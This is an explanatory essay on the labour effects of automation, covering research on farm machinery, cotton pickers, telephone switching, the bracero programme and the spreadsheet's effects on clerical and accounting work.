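French studied farming counties across the country and measured mechanisation by the growth in the value of farm machinery per acre between 1910 and 1920. Few farms had a tractor by 1920, so this measure reflects larger ploughs and other implements as well as tractors. French used the ruggedness of a county's fertile land as an instrument for mechanisation, because rough ground made tractors and wide implements harder to use. Ruggedness is calculated by comparing the height of each point on a map with that of neighbouring points about ten metres away.

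Ruggedness would be a poor instrument if rugged counties had always been worse places to farm. French found no clear relationship between ruggedness and the productivity of farm labour in 1900, but by 1920 more rugged counties had lower productivity. Ruggedness also did not predict job changes among white-collar workers or labourers outside farming, which suggests that it affected jobs through agriculture.

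The table shows what happened by 1920 to men who were aged 25 to 55 and worked in farming in 1910. The effects are for a county with machinery investment one standard deviation higher, roughly the typical difference between a county and the average. Brackets again mark estimates that could easily be zero.

| | Farmers and family workers | Hired workers |
|---|---|---|
| Share who left farming, all counties | 28.8% | 49.8% |
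| Effect on the chance of leaving farming | (+2.5 points) | +9.8 points |
| Effect on the chance of having a job | (−0.1 points) | (+0.4 points) |
| Effect on estimated earnings | +27% | (+4%) |

The census did not ask about wages before 1940, so the earnings are estimates. French gave each wage-earner the average 1940 wage for his occupation in his county, and estimated farmers' earnings as the value of farm output per worker minus the cost of inputs, land, buildings and equipment.

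Mechanisation pushed hired men out of farming and raised the returns to those who ran the farms. A farmer who bought a bigger machine could let a hired man go more easily than a member of his own family, and he kept the gain in output.

Hired men who left farm wage work usually moved into better-paid occupations. These paid $1,046 a year on average, against $777 for all the men who had been hired workers in 1910. In counties that mechanised faster, however, the men who left went into occupations that paid about 10 per cent less than those entered by leavers elsewhere. That estimate is weak, but among the men French could find again in 1940, actual wages were about a third lower. French cannot rule out that the displaced men were less able to begin with, though they were no less literate.

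One possible reason for the poorer jobs is that many hired men looked for the same low-skilled local work at once, which held down its pay. French found that the displaced men were no more likely than others to leave their county. When French valued their new occupations at national instead of local wages, about three-quarters of the shortfall disappeared.

French roughly estimates that mechanisation explains at most 9 per cent of all moves out of farming between 1910 and 1920.

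French found no loss of employment, but Eisner did. The men's ages and the census dates may explain the difference. French's men were at most 65 when the census counted them again, whereas many of Eisner's were older. The 1920 census came at the end of a wartime boom in farm prices, and the 1930 census after a decade of farm distress. The studies also used different regions and instruments, so the disagreement has no single clear cause.

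### Sons in 1940

French then traced boys who were 12 or younger in 1910 and lived with a father who worked in farming. By 1940, farmers' sons who worked outside agriculture earned about 17 per cent more if their home county had mechanised one standard deviation faster. The sons of hired workers earned about the same as their peers elsewhere.

Among sons whose fathers had left farming by 1920, those from counties that mechanised faster earned about 24 per cent less than the others. The estimate comes from fewer than 13,000 sons and is only marginally significant. The machines had already arrived when the fathers chose to leave, so differences between the fathers in the two groups could explain part of the gap.

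These gains for farmers' sons seem to contradict the lower wages that Eisner found among farm boys, but much of the difference comes from who is in each sample. French's wage figures leave out the sons who farmed, while Eisner's include them, and tractors kept more boys in farming. The comparison groups also differ. Eisner compared farm boys with other boys in their county, while French compared farmers' sons with farmers' sons elsewhere.

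French estimates that farmers' sons in mechanising counties got about half a year more schooling, but describes the schooling estimates as imprecise. Eisner finds that farm boys were less likely to reach high school. Both findings could be true if other boys in the same counties gained even more schooling, but neither study settles this.

Sons' wages also varied more in the flatter counties, where machinery spread faster. More sons there earned very little, and more earned a great deal. The difference was greatest among sons whose fathers had left farming.

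To weigh gains against losses, French built a model in which workers choose occupations, lose some of their skill when they switch and pass part of it on to their children. In simulations, about 84 per cent of people were better off over their lifetimes with the new machinery and 16 per cent were worse off. The losses came to 11 per cent of the gains, and children bore about a fifth of the losses. These figures are illustrative, because the model fits some of its target data poorly. For instance, it puts farmers at 57 per cent of employment in 1910, against 29 per cent in the census.

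### When the factories stopped hiring

The hired men in French's study left farming when other employers wanted workers. During the Depression, those jobs were no longer available. The American farm population had fallen from 32 million at the start of the 1920s to 30.5 million by 1927, but it grew by 2 million between 1930 and 1933 because people left towns for farms and many who would have left farms stayed.

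Boone and Wilse-Samson (2023) examined where these people went in *Structural Change and Internal Labor Migration*. They too relied on ruggedness, measured as the average slope of the land in each county. Rural counties with steeper land had fewer tractors and less machinery in 1930. They used county totals for farm population and also linked more than 9 million men between the 1930 and 1940 censuses. Because the 1940 census asked people where they had lived in 1935, they could tell where each man lived in 1930, 1935 and 1940.

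Researchers found that people moved towards the farms with the least machinery, which tended to be on steeper land. A county whose average slope was 10 percentage points steeper, about one standard deviation, had 5 per cent more growth in its farm population between 1930 and 1935. The share of its farms that took in someone from a town was 1.5 percentage points higher.

Farms on flatter land were more mechanised, and they lost people. A man living on a farm in 1930 was 1.9 percentage points more likely to leave the county by 1935 if the land was one standard deviation flatter. But he was no more likely to leave farm life, so the additional leavers mostly went to other farms. In better economic times, displaced farm workers might have found factory jobs.

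Boone and Wilse-Samson argue that many of these men ended up in subsistence farming, growing food mainly for their own households. The linked records show only that a man lived on a farm, so this part of the argument relies on county statistics. In a county with land one standard deviation steeper, the value of vegetables grown for home use in 1935 was about 14 per cent higher, after adjusting for the 1930 value. Family members did more of the farm work in steeper counties, but the number of hired workers was no greater. Unemployment was also higher there by 1937, but not in 1930. This pattern fits people looking for food and shelter much better than people moving to take farm jobs.

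Farm residents who owned their homes were much less likely than tenants to leave their county. Counties with many tenant farms attracted the fewest newcomers and had the largest falls in farm population, in part because landlords could force tenants off the land. Like the hired men of 1910, tenants had little claim on the gains from the machines that replaced them.

Among men living off the farm in 1930, 18.7 per cent of Black men and 8.3 per cent of white men had moved to a farm by 1935. Two-thirds of the northern Black men who moved to a farm went to the South, compared with about one in twenty of the northern white men who did. The Black men who went south temporarily reversed the migration that had taken many Black southerners to northern cities.

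Boone and Wilse-Samson do not present their estimates as the effect of a tractor. Flatter counties also had larger farms that sold more of what they grew, so the collapse in crop prices may have hurt them more. The New Deal then paid farmers to plant less, which could also have displaced workers. When they allowed for these payments, one set of estimates became much smaller, although the relationship between slope and migration remained strong. Between 1860 and 1940, that relationship appeared only in the 1930s. Machinery alone would not explain this, since farms were also mechanising before 1930.

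Much of the fall in farm employment took place during the boom after the Second World War. Workers who left mechanised farms in the early 1930s entered an economy that was also losing jobs elsewhere. This timing weakens the common argument, which Boone and Wilse-Samson point to in a 2017 McKinsey Global Institute report, that the fall is largely reassuring about automation.

### What census linking misses

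Much of this evidence comes from linked census records, which have serious gaps. Researchers can match a person only if the name, age and birthplace in two censuses agree closely enough to identify one individual. They can't match anyone who died or emigrated between censuses, or people they can't tell apart, such as two men called John Smith who were both born in Ohio in 1885. *The Gendered Impacts of Perceived Skin Tone* (2026), a study of African American siblings, reports links for 17 to 52 per cent of its subjects and describes these rates as comparable with or better than those in other historical work. Boone and Wilse-Samson matched 15 per cent of men. French's sample contains about 6 per cent of eligible farm workers.

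The people who can be linked are not typical. Black men made up 15.9 per cent of the farm workers French wanted to study but 8.8 per cent of those he could link. Illiterate men were also harder to link, and home-owners easier. French's estimates therefore give less weight to poorer workers, among whom hired hands were probably more common. Researchers can give extra weight to the kinds of people who are hard to link, as the sibling study does, but this corrects only for traits that the census recorded.

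Some links join the records of two different people. Boone and Wilse-Samson found that 33.1 per cent of their linked men appeared to change county between 1930 and 1935, but this figure depends on the links being correct. Only 11.9 per cent reported a move between 1935 and 1940, which can be measured from a single census form without a link. If the true rates were similar, about one link in five was false. They tried four other sets of links and obtained similar results.

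False links can also bias the results. Eisner's links were slightly more accurate in counties that grew more wheat and hay and had more tractors. In the other counties, a farm boy was more likely to be matched to a stranger, who would probably live elsewhere and do other work. Boys from those counties would therefore seem to leave home and farming more often than they did, and boys from the tractor counties would seem unusually likely to stay. Comparing neighbours does not fully remove this error, because a false link distorts the results more for boys who grew up on farms than for those who didn't. The gap in accuracy was slight, so it may explain some of the boys' higher rate of farming but is unlikely to explain all of it.

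### Telephone operators

The farm studies link records only for men, mainly because changes of surname make women hard to match. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2020) overcame this problem for telephone operators, most of whom were young women, by using links based on genealogical records.

*Automation and the Fate of Young Workers* examines new entrants and incumbents separately. For new entrants, it compares successive groups of young women in each city before and after the city's telephone exchange first changed to mechanical switching. For incumbents, it links women in the 1920 and 1930 censuses to their records in the next census. It then compares operators with working women of the same age, race, birthplace and family situation who lived in similar neighbourhoods. It does this both in cities that automated over the following decade and in cities that did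 not.

Young women who came of age after the change were as likely to have a job as those before them. Fewer became operators, but clerical work and lower-skilled service jobs grew enough to make up for it. Ten years after the change, women who had already been operators were more likely to be in a lower-paid occupation or to have stopped working.

The split between older and younger telephone operators matches the one Eisner found on Midwestern farms. The two findings cover different industries and sexes and use different methods of linking records, so the split is less likely to be an accident of one dataset. New entrants adjusted differently in the two industries. Farms still needed people after the tractor arrived, so a farm boy could learn a changed version of his father's work. Mechanical switching left few operators' jobs to enter, so later groups of young women depended on offices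 and service businesses in their city to hire them.

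## Whether machines pushed workers off the land or better jobs drew them away, 1940 to 1964

After 1940 American factories were hiring again. Someone who gave up picking cotton in 1955 may have left because a machine had taken the work, or because a job in Chicago paid more. Economists call the first cause push and the second pull. A count of farm workers can't separate them, since it falls by one either way. But if most people left for better jobs, the machines largely replaced workers who had already gone, and so did much less harm.

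Farm wages rise when better jobs draw workers away, because farmers have to pay more to keep them, and fall when machines leave more workers than jobs. Timing also helps distinguish the two, because workers leave before the machines arrive if better jobs are drawing them away. The two forces can also reinforce each other. A planter who is short of workers may buy a machine that then replaces people who would have stayed, so wages show only which force was stronger.

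Prices are a third source of evidence. When farming becomes more productive, food gets cheaper relative to manufactured goods, and farms need fewer workers because people buy only a little more food. When industry becomes more productive, manufactured goods get cheaper relative to food, and factories can offer wages that draw people off the land. *Structural Change Out of Agriculture* (Alvarez-Cuadrado and Poschke, 2011) built a model with both channels and applied it to 12 industrialised countries since the nineteenth century. It found that the pull from industry dominated until 1920 and the push from farming after 1960. Tractors and cotton pickers spread through the American South mostly between those dates, so the result does not show which mattered more there. The method also counts better seeds and fertiliser as push, because they raise farm productivity just as machines do.

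### Picking cotton by hand and by machine

In 1946 machines harvested about 90 per cent of the country's small-grain acreage and almost none of its cotton. Pickers walked the rows with sacks and pulled the cotton by hand. Growers paid them for every 100 pounds of seed cotton, meaning cotton with the seeds still in it. In 1960 a bale of clean fibre took 1,334 pounds of seed cotton in Mississippi and 1,597 pounds in Arizona. Many Southern pickers were sharecroppers, tenants who worked a landowner's fields in return for part of the crop. Western growers hired local people and migrants for the season.

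International Harvester began commercial production of a mechanical cotton picker in April 1948. Its engineers had mounted a one-row machine on the back of a Farmall tractor and driven the tractor down the rows in reverse. Wet, barbed spindles turned through the plants and pulled out the cotton.

The mechanical picker replaced only harvest labour. Until the late 1950s, hand labour was still the best way to thin and weed the young plants. Southern landlords had earlier put off buying tractors because they needed their tenants for the harvest. Planters with mechanical pickers still needed people for weeding, and many kept their workers until chemical weedkillers became reliable.

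*Better Opportunities or Worse?* (Grove and Heinicke, 2003) compares what each method cost the grower, including recruiting, housing and transporting pickers. The table gives these costs in cents per pound of fibre at 1960 prices.

| | Machine, 1949 | Hand, 1949 | Machine, 1964 | Hand, 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | 6.9 | 13.1 | 3.3 | 10.5 |
| Mississippi Delta | 9.4 | 11.8 | 5.6 | 7.7 |
| Southeast | 11.1 | 10.7 | 8.0 | 8.5 |

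Western growers mechanised cotton picking first, the Delta followed steadily through the 1950s, and the Southeast picked almost entirely by hand until about 1960. Cost explains most of this order, but not all. In the Delta, machine picking was cheaper than hand picking from the start, yet Lee Wilson and Company, which farmed 50,000 acres in Arkansas, did not begin using machines to pick until the late 1950s. Some planters chose to replace workers with machines only as the workers left.

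The piece rate paid to hand pickers also fell, by 31 per cent after inflation between 1949 and 1964, about twice the fall in the price of cotton. If workers had mainly been leaving for better jobs, growers would have had to raise the rate.

### How much of the decline was the machine's doing

People who were there disagreed about whether machines pushed workers off the land. Delta planters told researchers in 1954 that machines had displaced nobody on their land. A Mississippi tenant farmer remembered machines harvesting more of the crop each year until hand pickers were left with only the ends of the rows. In South Carolina, 75 to 100 growers bought mechanical pickers in 1950 in case workers ran short, but kept harvesting by hand.

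The economists Willis Peterson and Yoav Kislev made the first statistical estimate in 1986. They attributed 79 per cent of the decline in hand picking to higher factory wages and 21 per cent to cheaper machines. The historian Donald Holley later put the split at 60 to 40. Both estimates cover only these two causes, and both are hard to reconcile with the fall in pickers' pay.

Grove and Heinicke included more causes. They used annual figures for 12 states from 1949 to 1964, leaving out Texas and Oklahoma, where growers used a different kind of machine. They measured labor by the quantity of cotton harvested by hand, because no record exists of the hours people spent picking. On the demand side, they allowed for the cost of machine picking, the price of cotton, yields and government limits on planting. On the supply side, they included factory pay, averaged between the worker's own state and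 the state where most of its migrants went.

In their main calculation, the cost of machine picking fell by 4.14 per cent a year. They estimated that each 1 per cent fall in this cost reduced growers' demand for hand pickers by about 1.59 per cent, so the full fall reduced demand by 6.57 per cent a year. After allowing for the effect on pay, they estimated that cheaper machines reduced the amount of hand-picked cotton by 5.72 per cent a year. That is 47 per cent of the actual fall, which was 12.3 per cent a year between 1952 and 1964.

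The table shows four versions of the estimate, as percentages of the annual fall in hand-picked cotton. A minus sign means the factor worked against the fall.

| Version | Cheaper machines | Lower cotton price | Higher non-farm pay | Higher yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply and demand estimated separately | 47 | 3 | 4 | −24 |
| The same, with yields affecting supply only | 10 | 4 | 26 | −27 |
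| One combined equation | 56 | 9 | −7 | −39 |
| Combined equation, allowing for shocks in each year | 65 | 17 | −4 | −32 |

The second row follows Peterson and Kislev's approach and gives nearly the same answer. Non-farm pay accounts for 26 per cent of the decline and machines for 10 per cent, a ratio of 2.6 to one. Together they explain little more than a third of the decline, so the earlier figure of 79 per cent was a share of the part explained by these two causes, not of the whole decline. Leaving yields out of labour demand also distorts the estimate for machines, because yields rose as machine costs fell.

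The first row also has a weakness, because the same calculation implies that cheaper machines alone would have cut pickers' pay by 30 per cent a year, when it actually fell by about that much in fifteen years. The implied wage change depends on the model's estimates of how growers and workers respond to pay, which are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The combined equation does not need those estimates, and it gives the machine a larger share.

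The effect of non-farm pay is harder to measure. Western states had the highest cotton yields, and California also had the highest non-farm pay, so the method can't easily separate the effects of yields and pay. That probably explains the implausible minus signs. In a version limited to 13 years, non-farm pay accounts for 14 per cent. Machines mattered more than pay in every version except the one modelled on Peterson and Kislev, but pay could plausibly account for between a few per cent and a quarter.

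Government programmes also reduced the amount of cotton to pick. The Soil Bank paid growers to plant grass instead of crops in 1956 to 1958 and in 1964. In 1958 it took 4.9 million acres out of cotton, 29 per cent of the area planted two years earlier. Growers in Georgia planted 43 per cent of the acreage the government allowed them, while those in Arizona planted 96 per cent. Grove and Heinicke had no state figures for the land withdrawn and could only mark the years in which the programme ran, so they could not give it a share comparable with those in the table. In those years, hand-picked cotton fell by at least 13.8 per cent more than the other factors would predict, about one and a half times the average annual fall. This estimate could include the effects of anything else those four years had in common, though a search for other causes found no obvious candidate. Year-to-year changes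 in the separate acreage limits had almost no measurable effect.

None of these figures measures migration. A family that lost its picking work might stay in the county for years, and many people left the South for reasons unconnected with the harvest, including segregation. Heinicke's earlier study attributed at most a quarter of Black migration from the South in the 1950s to the mechanical picker. Machines could therefore have ended most hand picking while most migrants left for other reasons. The historian Gavin Wright suggested that the pull of better jobs mattered more in the 1940s, when the war turned a surplus of cotton workers into a shortage, and that the push off the land mattered more in the 1950s. Picking pay fell after 1949, which fits his view of the 1950s.

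### The 1927 flood

The Mississippi Delta lost workers well before the machines arrived. In the spring of 1927 the Mississippi broke its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. The Red Cross set up camps that held 45 per cent of the Black population of the flooded areas in Mississippi, Louisiana and Arkansas. Local planters controlled many of the camps. They forced Black men to work on the levees, and guards beat people who tried to leave. After leaving the camps, many families moved to Chicago and other northern cities instead of returning to the plantations.

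Hornbeck and Naidu (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, used the 1927 flood to study how farming changes when workers suddenly leave. They followed 163 counties in four states from 1900 to 1970 and compared flooded with unflooded counties in the same state that had similar figures before the flood. Between 1920 and 1930 the Black share of the population fell by 14 per cent more in a fully flooded county than in an unflooded one, and it had not recovered by 1970. Linked census records show that Black residents of flooded counties were 17.8 percentage points more likely to leave their state, while white residents were no more likely to leave than those elsewhere.

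Machinery came later. By 1930 flooded counties had only replaced what they had lost, including their mules. By 1940 the value of their farm equipment had risen well above that of the comparison counties, and the gap kept growing until 1970. Flooded counties had about 0.01 more tractors per farm than comparison counties in 1930, 0.04 more in 1940 and 0.17 more in 1954. Their farms also became larger, particularly in the 1950s and 1960s, when mechanical pickers became available.

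The equipment gap between flooded and unflooded counties widened over time. If farmers had only been replacing equipment the flood destroyed, investment would have risen quickly and the gap would then have narrowed as other counties replaced their own equipment. Hornbeck and Naidu also looked at counties beside other large Southern rivers, which had not flooded, and found no similar loss of Black residents or growth in machinery. The link to the flood is much less certain by the 1960s, because other changes could have affected the two groups of counties differently.

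Planters did not welcome the change. The old methods had been profitable because labour was cheap and could not easily leave. LeRoy Percy, one of the Delta's most powerful landowners, called the loss of labour the most serious problem facing planters in the flooded districts. Land values did not jump after the flood, as they would have if buyers had expected machinery to make the land more profitable. One of the largest plantation companies tried tractors in the early 1930s but put off adopting them until the Second World War because the public disapproved of the unemployment they would cause.

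### The end of the bracero programme

From 1942 to 1964, the bracero agreements allowed Mexican men to work on American farms for a season, usually six weeks to six months. At its height the programme brought in almost half a million workers a year. President Kennedy argued that it harmed the wages and employment of American farm workers. His administration made braceros more expensive to hire from 1962, and the Johnson administration ended the programme on 31 December 1964. If a shortage of workers raises pay, farm wages should then have risen fastest in the states that had relied most on braceros.

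Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, tested this with records from government archives, because nobody had compiled the number of braceros in each state. They measured each state's exposure by the Mexican share of its hired seasonal farm workers in 1955. The share was above 20 per cent in six states, including California and Texas, while many others had no braceros. They compared how wages and employment changed after 1964 in more and less exposed states, allowing for lasting differences between states and for national trends.

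Their model predicts that, in a state where braceros had been 30 per cent of the workforce, farm wages would rise by about 12 per cent if growers changed nothing, and by about 3 per cent if growers could buy more equipment of the kind they already used. Wages in the exposed states in fact rose slightly more slowly than in states without braceros. The main estimate rules out a positive effect of more than about 1.5 per cent in such a state, which is below both predictions.

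Clemens and colleagues also found no significant rise in the number of domestic seasonal workers, though this result is less precise. One estimate, which uses every state and year, is consistent with anything from a fall of nearly a third to a rise of a fifth in a state where braceros were 30 per cent of seasonal workers. Unauthorised workers probably did not replace the braceros in the short run. More than 99.5 per cent of the braceros who arrived in 1963 and 1964 registered as returning to Mexico, and border arrests did not rise substantially in the years just after the programme ended.

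Clemens and colleagues' explanation is that growers changed how they farmed. Suppose a district has 1,000 acres of tomatoes, and each 100 acres takes 20 workers to harvest by hand or 10 with a machine. With 180 workers, growers can harvest 800 acres by hand and 200 by machine. If 60 workers leave, the remaining 120 can still harvest the whole crop, with 200 acres done by hand and 800 by machine. As long as growers use both methods, the wage stays at the level where the two cost the same, and the shortage changes only how many acres are harvested each way.

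California's tomato growers did much the same. A harvester that roughly doubled each worker's output had been on sale since the late 1950s, but few growers bought one until the bracero programme ended, when they adopted it rapidly. Ohio's growers, who had hardly used braceros, did not make this switch. Where no suitable machine existed, growers cut production. Clemens and colleagues examined six such crops, including asparagus, strawberries and lettuce, and found large and lasting declines in five of them relative to states that had used fewer braceros.

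The shortage also seems to have influenced what inventors worked on. San (2020), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, matched patents to crops and found that patenting rose sharply after 1964 for crops that had depended more on braceros. It stayed higher for over fifteen years, and rose more for the tasks that used the most labour. The shortage was fairly small, since braceros had made up only about 11 per cent of seasonal farm workers before the programme ended.

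Labour scarcity explains a good deal about when and where growers mechanised, but it led to quick change only when a workable machine was on sale. Tomato growers had one in 1964 and switched almost at once. Delta planters lost workers in 1927, more than twenty years before they could buy a cotton picker, and changed slowly. In cotton after 1949, the evidence points mainly to machines pushing workers out, because the machine became cheaper while pickers' pay fell.

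### Who bore the cost

Mae Bertha Carter, a cotton worker, recalled the arrival of the mechanical pickers as "the time we was told to leave the farm". Sharecroppers and tenants often received part of their pay as housing, so a family could lose its home along with its work. Black workers made up a large part of the Southern harvest workforce, and Jim Crow laws and customs limited the other jobs open to them. Migrants who left the South tended to have more schooling and better prospects than those who stayed. Grove and Heinicke suspect that many who stayed did badly, and note that the old cotton belt still has some of the deepest rural poverty in the country.

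Public money paid for part of the change. A 1946 act doubled federal funds for agricultural research, which helped develop the machines, chemicals and plant varieties that made hand labour unnecessary. The Soil Bank then paid growers to leave cotton unplanted. Displaced farm workers received almost no help, and petitions for retraining or relocation grants failed.

Mechanisation may have helped Black Americans in the longer run, though the gains came too late for many of the older pickers. The economists Lee Alston and Joseph Ferrie argue that Southern landowners used their influence in Congress to block federal welfare programmes while they needed cheap, dependent labour, and stopped once machines could do the work. Grove and Heinicke think mechanisation also gave landowners less reason to oppose civil rights laws.

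When the bracero programme ended, the Mexican workers lost their seasonal jobs, and domestic workers gained little or nothing in pay. Farm values fell more in the counties most exposed to the change, which San takes as evidence that landowners had neither expected nor wanted it.

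## What the spreadsheet did to accounting work after 1979

VisiCalc, the first electronic spreadsheet for personal computers, went on sale in October 1979. Farm statisticians recorded acres, horses and man-hours, but nobody kept comparable records of office work. The evidence on the spreadsheet's effects therefore comes mostly from users' recollections and counts of people in each occupation.

### One change on a paper sheet

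Accountants used the word "spreadsheet" long before they had computers. It meant a large ruled sheet, often two facing pages of a ledger, with a row for each kind of income or cost and a column for each month or year. Totals from several sheets went into a larger master sheet.

Suppose a shop expects to sell $10,000 of goods in January and to increase sales by 10 per cent a month. The goods cost the shop 60 per cent of what it charges, and rent and wages come to $3,000 a month. The owner's bank asks what happens if sales grow by only 5 per cent a month. The table shows the plan in dollars, with an arrow wherever a figure has to change.

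| | January | February | March | Quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 10,000 | 11,000 → 10,500 | 12,100 → 11,025 | 33,100 → 31,525 |
| Cost of goods | 6,000 | 6,600 → 6,300 | 7,260 → 6,615 | 19,860 → 18,915 |
| Rent and wages | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| Profit | 1,000 | 1,400 → 1,200 | 1,840 → 1,410 | 4,240 → 3,610 |

One new assumption changes nine of the sixteen figures, and the accountant has to work through them in order. March sales depend on February sales, the cost of goods depends on sales, and profit depends on both. Three of the totals then have to be added again. As a check, the accountant works out total profit twice, by adding the monthly profits across the bottom row and by subtracting the costs down the last column. If the two answers differ, the sheet contains a mistake. A similar plan for a full year would have 36 figures to change, and any master sheet that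 used the year's profit would also need correcting.

Allen Sneider, an accountant in Boston in the 1970s, recalled in an interview that a single change of this kind could take a day (Goldstein 2015, *How The Electronic Spreadsheet Revolutionized Business*).

### VisiCalc, Lotus 1-2-3 and Excel

Companies could already run financial models on mainframes, the large central computers of the time. *A History of Microcomputer Spreadsheets* (Power, 2000) traces the idea of a computerised accounting spreadsheet to a 1964 book and describes the mainframe programs that followed as difficult and slow to use. In most companies, only the data-processing staff could run them.

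Dan Bricklin thought of a simpler version in 1978, while he was a student at Harvard Business School. His prototype had five columns and twenty rows. Bob Frankston, a programmer he knew from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, rewrote it to fit into 20 kilobytes of memory, small enough for an Apple personal computer.

In VisiCalc, each cell holds either a number or a formula that refers to other cells. In the shop's plan, the growth rate would have its own cell. The cell for February sales would multiply January sales by one plus the growth rate, and the cell for February profit would subtract two cells from a third. When the owner types 5 in place of 10, the program recalculates every cell that depends on the growth rate, and all nine figures change within seconds. Mitch Kapor, who later founded the rival company Lotus, told Power that VisiCalc was new in letting users work directly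 on the grid of formulas and see the result, though the grid itself was probably not a new idea.

Lotus 1-2-3 appeared in January 1983 and added charts, simple database functions and macros, which are stored sequences of commands that can be replayed. Lotus took in $53 million in its first year of sales and $156 million in its second. Microsoft released Excel for the Apple Macintosh in 1985, with mouse-operated menus, and by the 1990s it led the market. All three programs did the same job for the shop's nine figures. The later ones mainly made it easier for people without training in accounting or computing to do that job themselves.

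Spreadsheets hide formulas behind the numbers, which created a new source of error. The investment bank JP Morgan lost $6 billion partly because a formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the bank's risks look half as large as they were. Spreadsheets therefore need more checking for such mistakes than paper sheets did, because the working on paper was visible.

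### What people did with the time they saved

The journalist Steven Levy (1984) interviewed early spreadsheet users, including Don Jackson, a Cincinnati accountant with 40 to 50 clients, mostly small businesses. Before he used a spreadsheet, if a client asked how a billing plan would look with an interest rate of 18 per cent instead of 15, Jackson had to re-enter every figure into a calculator, and an employee checked the results. The work took about twenty hours this way and 15 minutes on a spreadsheet. The program took over both Jackson's calculations and the employee's checking.

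Jackson would have had to answer eighty times as many such questions to fill the same twenty hours. Levy gives no count of how many he did answer, but other users were clearly asking more. Before spreadsheets, Archie Barrett, who worked for the House Armed Services Committee, barely had time to add up a defence budget. With a spreadsheet he could also ask what would happen if the army ordered fewer tanks, or more. One restaurant owner ran fifteen versions of a renovation plan. Sneider, by then a partner in a national accounting firm, built a model that let a client who was thinking of paying $12 million for an artificial-turf factory vary the production lines, stock, wages and mortgage rate. The client did not buy the factory and went into business selling spreadsheet templates instead.

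As calculation became cheaper, people also wanted more of it. Executives who had received figures once a quarter began to ask for them monthly, weekly or even daily. Companies used spreadsheets to check stock each day, list customers who had not paid, and compare the performance of truck drivers or salespeople. Frankston told Levy that managers who would once have guessed "now feel obligated to run the numbers".

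After 1979, many managers did some of the extra work themselves, although business students in the 1970s had regarded filling in spreadsheets as a dull job for accountants, junior analysts and secretaries. At the Connecticut Mutual insurance company, the chief financial officer could not get certain figures from his specialists, so he took an Apple computer and a copy of VisiCalc home for the weekend and produced them by Monday. When a task moves from a clerk to a manager, the employer needs fewer hours from clerks, but the manager's extra work does not appear in the statistics as an accounting job.

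Levy's evidence is limited because several of the people he interviewed made or sold spreadsheets, others were enthusiasts, and none measured hours across a whole firm. One of his stories suggests that clients did not always benefit at first. An accountant with a rush job finished it in an hour or two, left it on his desk for two days, then sent it off and was praised for working overtime. As long as clients kept paying for the old number of hours, they had no lower price to respond to.

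### Forecasts of clerical work in the 1980s

Clerical workers were the largest occupational group in the United States in 1980. They numbered about 19 million, or one worker in five, and nearly 80 per cent of them were women. *Clerical Employment and Technological Change* (Hunt and Hunt, 1986) reviewed four forecasts of how office automation would affect these jobs. One came from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) and the other three from university researchers: Leontief and Faye Duchin, Matthew Drennan, and a team led by David Roessner.

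| Forecast | Covers | Clerical jobs | All jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLS | whole economy, 1982–95 | slightly below average growth | +28% |
| Drennan | six office industries, 1978–90 | +34% | +45% |
| Leontief and Duchin | whole economy, 1982–95 | −1% | +34% |
| Roessner | banking and insurance, 1980–2000 | −31% | no forecast |

Leontief and Duchin assumed that a word processor would cut typing time by 80 per cent, that 70 per cent of typists would have one by 1990, and that nobody would order more typing as a result. Their model included productivity gains only from computers. Because computers did little of the work in farming, the model projected almost 46 per cent more farmers and farm workers by 1995, even though farm employment had been falling for decades.

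Roessner's team expected voice recognition and artificial intelligence to transform office work in the 1990s. It polled eight experts from each industry, then estimated how much time the new technology would save on each kind of clerical work. The forecast, applied to the team's figures, implies that the number of clerks who did computation and bookkeeping would fall from about 205,000 in 1980 to 134,000 in 2000.

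Hunt and Hunt thought both pessimistic forecasts were badly flawed, mainly because they in effect assumed that demand had a price elasticity of zero. Roessner projected banking and insurance business from past trends, and Leontief and Duchin took their demand figures from the BLS. Neither forecast allowed for cheaper office work lowering prices and bringing in more customers. Hunt and Hunt also objected that word processors create work, because people revise documents more often when revising is easy.

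Hunt and Hunt themselves were more hopeful. In a shorter report that year for the National Commission for Employment Policy, they attributed about 3 million of the roughly 4 million clerical jobs added between 1972 and 1982 to general economic growth. They attributed about 600,000 to the faster growth of industries that employ many clerks, and at most 450,000 to employers using more clerks per non-clerical worker. They concluded that clerical jobs would keep growing, though more slowly than jobs as a whole, and that a fall was extremely unlikely.

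These forecasts covered all clerical work, were based mostly on word processors and later technologies, and hardly mentioned the spreadsheet. Hunt and Hunt linked the spreadsheet to one small occupation, statistical clerks, whose numbers began to fall in 1980, but said they did not know whether microcomputers were the reason.

### Where the 400,000 and the 600,000 come from

Thirty years later, the spreadsheet had become a standard example of a technology that created more jobs than it destroyed. In the popular account, the United States has lost about 400,000 bookkeeping clerk jobs since 1980 and gained about 600,000 accounting jobs.

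The figures trace back to Planet Money, an economics programme on the American public radio network NPR. In a February 2015 broadcast, Goldstein, of Planet Money, reported that spreadsheet software had replaced many bookkeepers and accounting clerks while the number of accountants had grown, but he gave no numbers. Planet Money also made a full episode on the subject, *Episode 606* (2015), which the public radio station WUSF carried.

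The economics writer Tim Harford brought the numbers to a wider public, crediting them to Planet Money. The blog post *So is the spreadsheet an example of job-destroying automation?* quotes a Financial Times column in which Harford applied them to the 35 years after VisiCalc's launch, which would end in 2014. In the BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything*, he instead compared 1980 with "today" and wrote that the programs put hundreds of thousands of clerks out of work. He added that whether 600,000 is more than 400,000 is not really the point, because automation mostly changes the content of jobs. Neither version gives the job totals used to calculate the two differences, so checking them requires the official counts.

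### Recounting the clerks

Government statisticians made an unusually large change to their list of occupations just as the spreadsheet arrived. The 1980 census regrouped occupations and, for example, moved cashiers from clerical work to sales, which took 1.65 million people out of the clerical total without any of them changing jobs. The government's household survey, which supplies figures for the years between censuses, switched to the new list after 1982. A comparison of 1980 with the 2010s therefore spans a change in how occupations were classified.

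Hunt and Hunt converted the occupation counts from the 1950 to 1980 censuses to the 1970 list of occupations, using samples of households that the Census Bureau had classified under both an old list and a new one. The table shows their counts but gives the share of employment only for bookkeepers.

| | 1950 | 1960 | 1970 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers | 744,000 | 973,000 | 1,633,000 | 1,804,000 |
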